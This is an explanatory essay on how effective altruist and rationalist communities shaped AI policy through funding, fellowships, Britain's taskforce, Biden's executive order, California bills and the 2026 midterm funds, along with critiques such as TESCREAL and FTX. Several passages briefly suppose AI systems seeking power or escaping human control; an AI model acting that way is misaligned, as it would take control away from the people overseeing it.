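Others defend the work by pointing to what safety researchers achieved inside the companies. Their best-known achievement, training with human feedback, made models more obedient but also much easier to sell, and OpenAI used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Christiano, who helped to invent it, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that it had been worthwhile and that others would soon have found ways to make the models as useful.

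The accusation is therefore right that these people sped up AI, but nobody has shown by how much, and Landau-Taylor doesn't offer an estimate. In 2025 he also saw no good reason to expect superintelligence soon, and if he is right, a few lost years matter little. They matter a great deal to people who expect it by 2030, so the charge is most serious if the communities' own assumptions are correct. It also applies to Yudkowsky, who never ran an AI company but whose essays inspired people who did.

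### Halting development or backing the best company

By November 2026 advocates of AI safety were openly arguing about whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to help the most responsible ones stay ahead (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*). The split had been visible for at least a year. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* distinguishes people who want their own company or country to reach superintelligence first from people who oppose the race. It links the first group with voluntary commitments and the second with binding standards like those for medicines. It also mentions an employee of a leading company who would have signed the 2025 call for a ban if he hadn't feared for his career.

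Amodei no longer fits that division neatly, since he runs Anthropic, a leading company, and wants governments to regulate it. People who want a responsible company to lead AI development usually have Anthropic in mind. They argue that a leader can use its advantage to work on safety, share what it learns and set the terms on which others negotiate. They also argue that if it stopped alone, a less careful rival would take its place.

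The weakness of this plan is that it needs a lead large enough to allow a pause. Bostrom puts current leads at a few months, and Anthropic's revised policy doesn't require it to pause unless it has a significant lead. Helping Anthropic move ahead could create that lead, or could just make its rivals speed up. Its record is also mixed. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, and by late November the company was facing accusations of recklessness as it went public, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026).

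People who want a halt have to show that it is achievable, and pressing for it may use up goodwill that could have won smaller measures. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a post on LessWrong, asks sceptics to compare an international halt with what is likely to happen otherwise, not with a hopeful scenario in which the United States spends its whole lead on safety. That is fair, but supporters of a halt should likewise compare a responsible leader in AI with the badly enforced treaty that governments might actually sign, which could drive the research into secret military projects.

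Some members have changed jobs over this. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to work on independent evaluations, shortly before Jacob Coxon's more public resignation. 80,000 Hours has long advertised jobs at AI companies and hasn't told everyone to leave them. In October 2026 Rob Wiblin advised the companies' staff to ask whether their current project was their best opportunity to delay self-improving AI or keep it from going wrong, and to move immediately if it wasn't.

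## How their ideas, money and people reached governments

Effective altruists and rationalists first reached governments through experts rather than voters. Donors paid for research institutes and salaries, some of the people they supported joined or advised governments, and officials who knew little about advanced AI came to rely on them. The clearest results came in 2023, when Britain redirected a new AI taskforce towards safety and President Joe Biden ordered companies to report on their most powerful models. By the midterm elections of November 2026, AI had become an ordinary political issue, and the experts were competing for attention with voters angry about their electricity bills.

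### How much money there is

Organisations that give on effective altruist principles moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026). Roughly half went to global health, 30% to global catastrophic risks (which include pandemics as well as AI), about 10% to animal welfare and 5% to climate change. Lucas Moore, who coordinates these organisations for Giving What We Can, sorted the money by cause with Claude's help and calls the split rough.

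The table shows his estimates alongside two funders' own figures, from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). The last two rows are Moore's totals multiplied by his percentages.

| Funder and cause | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
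| Coefficient Giving: biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |
| GiveWell: global health | – | $418 million | Forecast to approach or pass $1 billion |
| All organisations: catastrophic risks | $240 million | $600 million | – |
| All organisations: global health | – | $1 billion | – |

In November 2026 Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that global health had for many years received much more money than AI. He was right about past funding. Even if all the money for catastrophic risks in 2025 had gone to AI, global health would still have received about $400 million more. An earlier tally, *Historical EA funding data* (2022), found that about 63% of the $2.6 billion granted since 2012 had gone to global health.

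His statement is a poor guide to 2026, though. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit over $1 billion to AI this year, about as much as GiveWell expects to grant for global health. Some of that money overlaps, because Coefficient Giving also pays for many of GiveWell's grants. The balance at Coefficient Giving had already shifted by 2025, when it approved $416 million for AI and biosecurity. It approved over $400 million for global health and farm animals that year, according to *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). A smaller funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave 86% of its $34 million to AI in 2025 (*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025)).

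Much of the AI money pays for technical research rather than policy work. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, will pay for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving has hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington but doesn't say how much of the total goes to policy.

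### From a grant to a government office

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, described how this money had reached Washington. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave $55 million to set up Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019, and another $42 million in 2021. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, later oversaw technology policy in Biden's White House.

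CSET, a research institute, probably improved the design of American export controls on computer chips, though the policy had plenty of other supporters. Saif Khan, an analyst at CSET, studied which countries made the machines that chip factories need, and recommended that the United States and its allies restrict sales of them to China. He then joined the staff of the National Security Council. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of both advanced chips and the machines. But the Trump administration had already pressed the Netherlands to withhold its most advanced chipmaking machines, and many officials wanted controls because they were worried about China's army rather than superintelligence.

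American law lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows who work temporarily in Congress or federal agencies. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. By the autumn of 2023, three senators who led the chamber's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing with Josh Hawley to require companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI, also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI.

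Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't tell Politico whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan, but said the senator makes his own decisions. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said Horizon pursues no particular policy, doesn't choose which offices fellows join, and doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said the funder had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. However, in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, and that the programme valued ideological diversity.

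Congress never passed the licensing plan, so the Horizon case shows that donors can pay for people who sit in the room while senators discuss a bill, but not that the fellows changed any law. Ethics specialists thought the access itself was a problem. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine denied that money motivated the group.

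Others advised officials without joining their staff. RAND, a large think tank by then led by Matheny, received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 for research on AI risks and $10 million in May for biosecurity. That April a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, emailed several outsiders a detailed plan for licensing AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesperson said he asked this because the plan wasn't final. The spokesperson also said that strict rules prevent donors from influencing RAND's analysis. Alstott later testified to a Senate panel about existential risk. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

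Two critics of the network, Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, feared that it would distract Congress from present harms such as biased software, and that licences would protect the leading companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted licences, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because they looked "like picking winners".

### Britain's taskforce and summit

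In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. At first, its stated purpose was largely to help Britain build and use such systems safely. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it. Two months earlier he had written an essay in the *Financial Times* that argued for slowing what he called the race to God-like AI.

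Under Hogarth, the taskforce focused on testing the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. Paul Christiano joined its advisory board, and its first outside partners included the Center for AI Safety and the evaluation team that became METR. Politico reported that researchers affiliated with effective altruism now largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI.

It is harder to show who persuaded the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to hold a summit. Open Philanthropy may have influenced him indirectly through the Center for AI Safety, which it gave $5.2 million late in 2022. The centre organised the one-sentence statement on extinction of May 2023. Sunak said publicly that the government was looking carefully at the warning, and he announced the summit about a week later. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had met him in person a few days before the statement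 came out. He also wanted Britain to lead the world in regulating AI, an ambition that ChatGPT had made popular.

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute, which tested GPT-6 Astra this year.

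The evidence that the communities influenced the taskforce's work is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they influenced Sunak's decision to create it. The communities could supply people who had already thought about how to test a model for dangerous abilities, when few others had.

### Biden's executive order

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. It required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computer operations to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10²³. The main threshold was a hundred times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and companies that crossed it only had to file reports.

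RAND's part in the order is the best-documented case of influence on a national decision. That December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role and had advanced the reporting rules. It cited a recording of an internal RAND meeting and a researcher who knew about the drafting. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in Biden's White House, and Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, had worked at CSET. The link between donor and decision is fairly direct here, though it's impossible to tell how much of RAND's access came from Open Philanthropy's money and how much from ties to old colleagues.

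The order also covered discrimination, privacy, jobs and visas for skilled workers, which other groups had pressed for. The leading AI companies had already promised in July to let outsiders test their models. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to the president's own worries.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Biden administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute alongside the order, and Christiano had led safety work there. The institute continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also survived in state law.

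### California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of three sponsors of SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that help develop and promote it. The other two sponsors were the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic inequality.

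The bill would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued developers if their carelessness led to a model causing mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and, after Wiener made several of them, said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law based on a model's size could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security.

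SB 1047 shows the communities' influence more directly than anything in Washington, because a group from inside them helped develop the text and the legislature passed it. But that influence was limited, since Newsom vetoed the bill. The companies had lobbied against it, but nobody outside Newsom's office can say whether their lobbying caused the veto.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a milder bill from Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who warn of dangers. The law has no equivalent of SB 1047's liability or shutdown rules. It mainly requires companies to publish safety policies they had already adopted voluntarily, and Anthropic endorsed it. New York's governor signed a similar law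 in December 2025, the RAISE Act, which State Assembly member Alex Bores had written. It takes effect in January 2027.

These communities had little influence on some state AI laws. Colorado's 2024 law, which Manny Rutinel helped write, was about discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. People who worry about that problem are often critics of effective altruism.

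### Why a small group had so much influence

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the group behind much of this work in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They call it an "epistemic community", roughly a network of people who share ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They aimed to describe the community in detail, so the study doesn't show whether its members' claims about AI are true.

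They trace three ideas that brought the members together: effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety. They then examine four ways in which members develop and spread these ideas:

- web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- research papers
- prize competitions

These activities can reinforce one another. A student might read about AI risk on LessWrong, get advice from 80,000 Hours, win an essay prize, and take a job at a think tank funded by the same donor as the prize. As members spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, an official who consults three of these institutions may hear the same view from each.

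*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists five conditions under which such groups gain influence:

- The issue is important and uncertain.
- Members know the decision-makers.
- Their goals fit those of existing institutions, and they have respected data.
- They arrive early, while the questions are still technical.
- They are more credible and united than their rivals.

Most of these conditions held in 2023. ChatGPT had just made the issue urgent, and Congress had few staff who understood it. Even supporters of Horizon told Politico that it was filling a gap the government should have filled. Raji, whose side was trying to build its own network, complained that effective altruists were "so organized" and "so homogenous in their ideology". The group most lacked respected data, since estimates of extinction risk rest largely on judgement.

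The same closeness can lead everyone to share a mistake. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" partly to rationalist norms, such as a preference for settling moral questions by calculation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems. For *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) read ten papers on alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. One person's review of ten papers can't establish how common such checks are, but it is worrying that the review found none.

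Effective altruists and rationalists disagree fiercely about how large the risk of an AI catastrophe is, but the greater danger may be that they all focus on that question. An official who relied on them alone might hear a wide range of views about extinction and hardly anything about other problems, such as biased hiring software.

### The political funds of 2026

By 2026 both sides of the argument had raised money to influence elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). On the other side, Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

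According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, the two sides also disagree about whether a single national system of rules should override state laws such as California's.

The two groups fought hardest over Bores, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost in June. Leading the Future's win alarmed many of OpenAI's employees, and after they protested, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports.

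| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates it backed for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41, with two races not yet called |

The win rates are weak evidence of either fund's power. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, and that both funds largely withdrew from direct support in the general election. The money also didn't guarantee that candidates would agree with the donors. After Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

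Public First's clearest gain is that Wiener and Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws, will sit in the House of Representatives. It is hard to say whether the fund is the work of effective altruists or of a company, because its largest donor, Anthropic, is an AI developer whose leaders share many of the movement's worries. Anthropic may want strict rules because it fears an AI takeover, because it expects to cope with such rules better than its rivals, or both. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, about four times as much as the two AI funds combined.

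### Data centres

On the same day, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other outlets' totals differ slightly. Some towns banned data centres, but many measures were narrower, such as 180-day pauses or limits on sites that draw more than 25 megawatts. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects (Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*).

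Effective altruists had little to do with these results. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that residents started more than half of the measures and that organisers heard mostly about utility bills. It traces much of the opposition to Memphis, where Black-led environmental groups fought pollution from a data centre belonging to Musk's company xAI. In Ohio, where voters passed about half of the restrictions, Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University found that worry about electricity costs was much the same in cities, suburbs and farming areas (FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026)).

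The local votes could still help people who want to slow AI down, since companies need data centres to train larger models. But if a town rejects a data centre, the company may just build it elsewhere, and voters who want cheaper electricity might welcome one with its own power station.

National polling mixes these concerns together. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the poll doesn't show how many were thinking of superintelligence. Two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good. NDTV Profit attributes the growing concern to data centres and to a series of cyber-attacks that used AI. Effective altruists had spent years explaining why AI systems might behave this way, so reporters and politicians already had an interpretation when the attacks happened.

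### What the new Congress may do

The Congress that meets in January 2027 will have a Democratic majority in both houses. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours counts at least 250 Democratic seats out of 435 in the House and 56 out of 100 in the Senate (Wiblin, in *The Congress that could decide AI*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to vote with a united Democratic party. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could win those votes, because Republican senators such as Hawley already want stricter rules.

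Overriding a veto from Trump, who opposes binding regulation, is much harder. It takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member votes, so by Wiblin's count Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. This favours Leading the Future, which only needs to stop or weaken a bill.

Wiblin sees four ways to make progress anyway. Congress could pass measures that both parties like, such as protection against the theft of AI models and tighter controls on chip exports. It could attach other measures, such as more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to spending bills that a president can't easily veto. Senators could question or reject Trump's nominees for jobs that involve AI. Committees could make company staff answer questions under oath, which needs no new law. Senator Ed Markey told Politico that technology executives would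 receive a large number of subpoenas.

The new majority doesn't necessarily share effective altruists' priorities. Greg Casar, who leads the House's progressive caucus, wants to protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". Hearings on electricity prices and lost jobs could easily take up the time that Wiblin would like spent on self-improving AI.

Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic did more than anything else to build support in Congress. He expects it will take something at least as shocking to change Trump's mind or produce enough votes to override him. He wants people to draft good legislation now so that it is ready if that happens, and he guesses the slogan will be "ban superintelligence".

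## Objections to the movement and its influence

Critics of effective altruism and rationalism often don't distinguish between the claim that people in these movements are untrustworthy and the claim that they are wrong about AI. The two claims need separate answers, because a person's character doesn't determine whether their warning is correct.

### Extinction and the harms AI does now

Many researchers in AI ethics study harms that are already happening, such as biased hiring software. Some say talk of extinction draws money and attention away from these harms. This objection to the communities' priorities could be right even if AI might kill everyone.

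Some prominent people have openly ranked extinction above other dangers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark as saying in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva also used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5% of all papers) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
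| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |

AI safety papers overtook AI ethics papers, but the number of ethics papers still almost quadrupled. The ethics share fell only at the general conferences, to 4.2% in 2025. Most of the safety papers weren't about catastrophe. Of the 2,182 safety papers published over the six years, 72% were about how models work inside, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave well. Only 28 dealt with keeping control of AI, deception, dangerous abilities or biological risks.

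Silva has better evidence about what safety researchers leave out. About 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, and no safety abstract names Black communities. Part of that gap exists because Silva defines most work on bias as ethics. But most of the frameworks AI companies use to decide when to hold back a model also have no trigger for racial discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's cover some discriminatory harm.

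In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction make the public care less about present problems. They ran three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a joint initiative of Zurich's universities. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which already worried them more than catastrophe did.

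Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The qualifier is appropriate because the experiments measured what people felt after reading headlines, and they can't show how a foundation divides its budget or a Senate committee its hearings. Money or time that these institutions spend on one danger isn't available for another. Discussing long-term risks therefore seems unlikely to distract the public from present ones, but it could still distract institutions.

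### "The TESCREAL Bundle"

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Time reports that her research institute studies the poorly paid workers AI companies depend on. She and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the term "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping sets of beliefs: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

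Gebru and Torres argue in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024) that these beliefs drive much of the effort to build general AI and descend from eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who had children. They say that the eugenicists' racism and contempt for disabled people survive among AI developers, and that these developers talk about "safety" to avoid accountability for harming marginalised groups.

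Some of the links to eugenics are real. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk briefly discussed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that humanity might become less intelligent because less intelligent people have more children. He expected genetic engineering to arrive long before this mattered. In 2023 he apologised for a 1990s email to the extropians' mailing list in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people.

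In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan asks whether the TESCREAL label explains anything. Brennan objects that Gebru and Torres treat separate philosophies as one movement and take thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. The label fits Bostrom and the young Yudkowsky fairly well, but not GiveWell, whose founders wanted to help the poor. It also covers both people who want superintelligence as soon as possible and people who want to ban it, so it can't explain what divides them.

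Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the history, that history doesn't show that AI is safe. The eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed the statistics of correlation, and researchers still use these methods because they work. The history would matter more if the argument for danger relied on a mistake inherited from eugenics. The most likely such mistake is the idea that intelligence is a single scale for ranking everyone. Carlsmith's version of the argument doesn't need that idea, since it only requires systems that beat people at particular tasks such as hacking and research.

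Silva writes that it is "no surprise" that a field so connected to eugenics doesn't treat discrimination as a catastrophe. A simpler explanation is that effective altruists' definition of existential risk leaves out most injustices, however cruel. Critics can object to that definition without knowing where its proponents' ideas came from.

Gebru and Torres want researchers to build testable systems for defined tasks and give up on all-knowing ones. MIRI's leaders, whom they criticise, also want companies to stop trying to build superintelligence.

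### September 2026

David Sacks attacked the movement long before Washington took much notice of it. In November 2025, when he was still Donald Trump's AI adviser, he blamed the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Roytburg (2025) described as an alleged $1 billion plot by a shadow network of effective altruists.

The wider campaign followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the developers of AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (International Business Times Australia, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no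 plan yet for aligning a superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

Coxon's accusation was narrower than many headlines suggested. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that competitive pressure would force it to (Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*).

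Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown came a few days later, and the administration responded early the next week:

- The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X.
- Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.
- Sacks repeated his phrase about the "Doomer Industrial Complex".
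- Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the whole thing is a hoax", as Scribner reported.

Trump also compared fears of AI with fears of climate change. According to Mother Jones, he wrote that the same people had made both predictions and "that HOAX never worked out for them". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of trying to "strong arm the United States military into submission" (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

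Axios later obtained an opposition-research memo on effective altruism that was circulating in the White House. Axios said one of Trump's political advisers had written it. Singer says in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that the memo called him the movement's philosophical reference point and revived his most controversial statements on unrelated subjects. AFP reports that it accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families", apparently because some of them work on the welfare of farmed shrimp.

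Very little of this was about whether AI is dangerous. Mother Jones points out that a New York Post story about Nate Soares focused on his private life and barely discussed his work. Trump's comparison does concern the evidence, because it implies that the people giving the warning have been wrong before. But most effective altruists didn't predict that climate change would end the world, which is why they ranked it far below AI. Climate scientists were also right in their central prediction, that the planet would warm.

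The administration had other reasons to be hostile. In February, Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that work without human intervention, and Singer thinks this may be why officials targeted the company. Forlini adds that officials feared that the US would fall behind China and that the stock market would drop. These motives don't show that the officials were wrong, just as a donor's motives don't show that a warning about AI is wrong.

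### An undemocratic network, and China

Michael's most serious accusation was that effective altruists were pouring money into Washington as part of a "coordinated campaign to scare people", which would benefit some established companies. The grants and fellowships are real, and few voters knew that a donor's money was paying for Senate staff. A person can object to that while agreeing with everything the fellows believe. The objection applies equally to AI investors who spend money to prevent regulation.

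Effective altruists are also an unrepresentative group. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which about 70% leaned left, 69% were male and 75% were white, with an average age of 32. But their concern about AI is widely shared. Forlini also cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Singer cites an Ipsos poll from March in which 66% wanted to slow AI's development. This agreement makes it harder to argue that a tiny sect is imposing its fears on everyone else, though it doesn't excuse hidden influence.

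More than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, asked him to have the government examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. Their letter came from Humans First, a group that effective altruists had helped to start. Some of the president's allies therefore suspect that the group is an "astroturf" campaign, one that hides its backers behind apparent grassroots support (Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*). If so, voters should know who paid for it, but that would not change the merits of inspecting models.

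One objection to slowing AI development is that it might hand the lead to China. This objection is stronger if people can control a superintelligence, because it would then matter enormously which country owned it. If they can't, the country that wins the race may only be the first to lose control. Someone who is unsure has to weigh both risks, and China's progress doesn't prove that the risk of losing control is imaginary. Coxon thought that companies already exaggerated the threat from China, and from each other, to justify going faster.

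### How the movement has answered

Singer at first thought the Defense Department's slogan was satire. He replied that GiveWell's donors have given over $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends, and that GiveWell estimates these donations will save more than 340,000 lives. He also cited a 2024 survey in which 61% of effective altruists wanted the movement's resources to go to reducing the present suffering of people and animals, while 35% favoured longer-term causes, which then included AI safety.

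These figures are good evidence against the claim that the movement cares only about distant or imaginary problems. They aren't evidence that AI is dangerous, and Singer doesn't use them that way. He says he has never been an "AI doomer" and has often criticised the attention some members give to extinction. But he believes AI could soon do extremely serious harm without killing everyone, and he fears that Trump's attacks will prevent countries from cooperating to control it.

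Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety. Many people at the movement's New York conference also denied that it is a single bloc. Members do disagree about whether to build superintelligence, slow it down or ban it. But people who disagree about policy can still depend on the same few donors, so these disagreements don't fully answer the complaint about a network.

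### What FTX showed

The collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, damaged the movement far more than any critic had. In November 2022, FTX customers tried to withdraw their money, and about $8 billion was missing. Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, had been using their deposits. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

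Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that he rejected rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" and thought the only rule that mattered was to do whatever produced the most good. She also said he would accept a coin toss that might destroy the world, provided that winning made the world more than twice as good. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked him a similar question in an interview, about a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of losing everything. Each bet raises the expected value by 2%:

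0.51 × 2 = 1.02

A person guided only by expected value should therefore take the bet again and again. After ten rounds the expected value is 22% higher, but the chance that anything survives is:

0.51¹⁰ = about 0.1%

Sam Bankman-Fried was willing to keep playing a hypothetical double-or-nothing game with the Earth at stake. The same reasoning can excuse fraud whenever the cause seems important enough. If a lie lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, a simple expected-value calculation would count it as saving 8,000 of the eight billion people now alive.

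Bankman-Fried may not have believed any of this. The New Republic takes his messages to a journalist after FTX collapsed as an admission that his altruism disguised a pursuit of wealth and power. If he was pretending, the FTX case shows that the movement was easy to fool, but it is much weaker evidence of where the movement's reasoning leads.

William MacAskill, who had encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn money for charity, condemned him and pointed out that leading effective altruists, including MacAskill himself, had argued against breaking ordinary moral rules for the greater good. There are practical reasons to keep such rules, since people overestimate the good their own schemes will do, and exposure can destroy the cause they meant to help. FTX's collapse ended a foundation that had promised more than $160 million in grants, many of them for reducing existential risk. But stating the right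 principle didn't protect the movement. The journalist Charlotte Alter reported in 2023 that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned some of its leaders about him years earlier.

The New Republic moves quickly from Bankman-Fried's conduct to the ideas of people who had nothing to do with it. It discusses Yudkowsky's high opinion of himself and his Harry Potter fan fiction, neither of which bears on whether AI systems would seek power. It also says Bankman-Fried planned to buy the island nation of Nauru as a refuge for effective altruists, but FTX's bankruptcy lawyers attributed that plan to his brother Gabriel and an officer of the company's foundation. The magazine accepts that many people interested in effective altruism are humbler about what they know and fund worthwhile projects.

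### People who trust only themselves

The Economist's editorial, carried by Hindustan Times, admires the movement's charitable work and its forecasts of AI progress, but fears what the movement's members might do with power. It argues that people who weigh the interests of billions can lose sight of one person's dignity, and that those who are sure they act for trillions may justify almost anything. Its examples are the French revolutionaries who executed nuns in the name of reason, and Lenin, who thought Marxist intellectuals understood workers' interests better than workers did.

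The Economist worries that controlling AI will give effective altruists great power, and that many of those in Silicon Valley think nobody else can be trusted with it. Its editorial warns that a small group of people could pursue a single mistaken goal, as effective altruists fear a machine might.

Coxon made much the same complaint from inside. He said Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but don't trust anyone else to act responsibly, so they feel obliged to build superintelligence themselves. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack.

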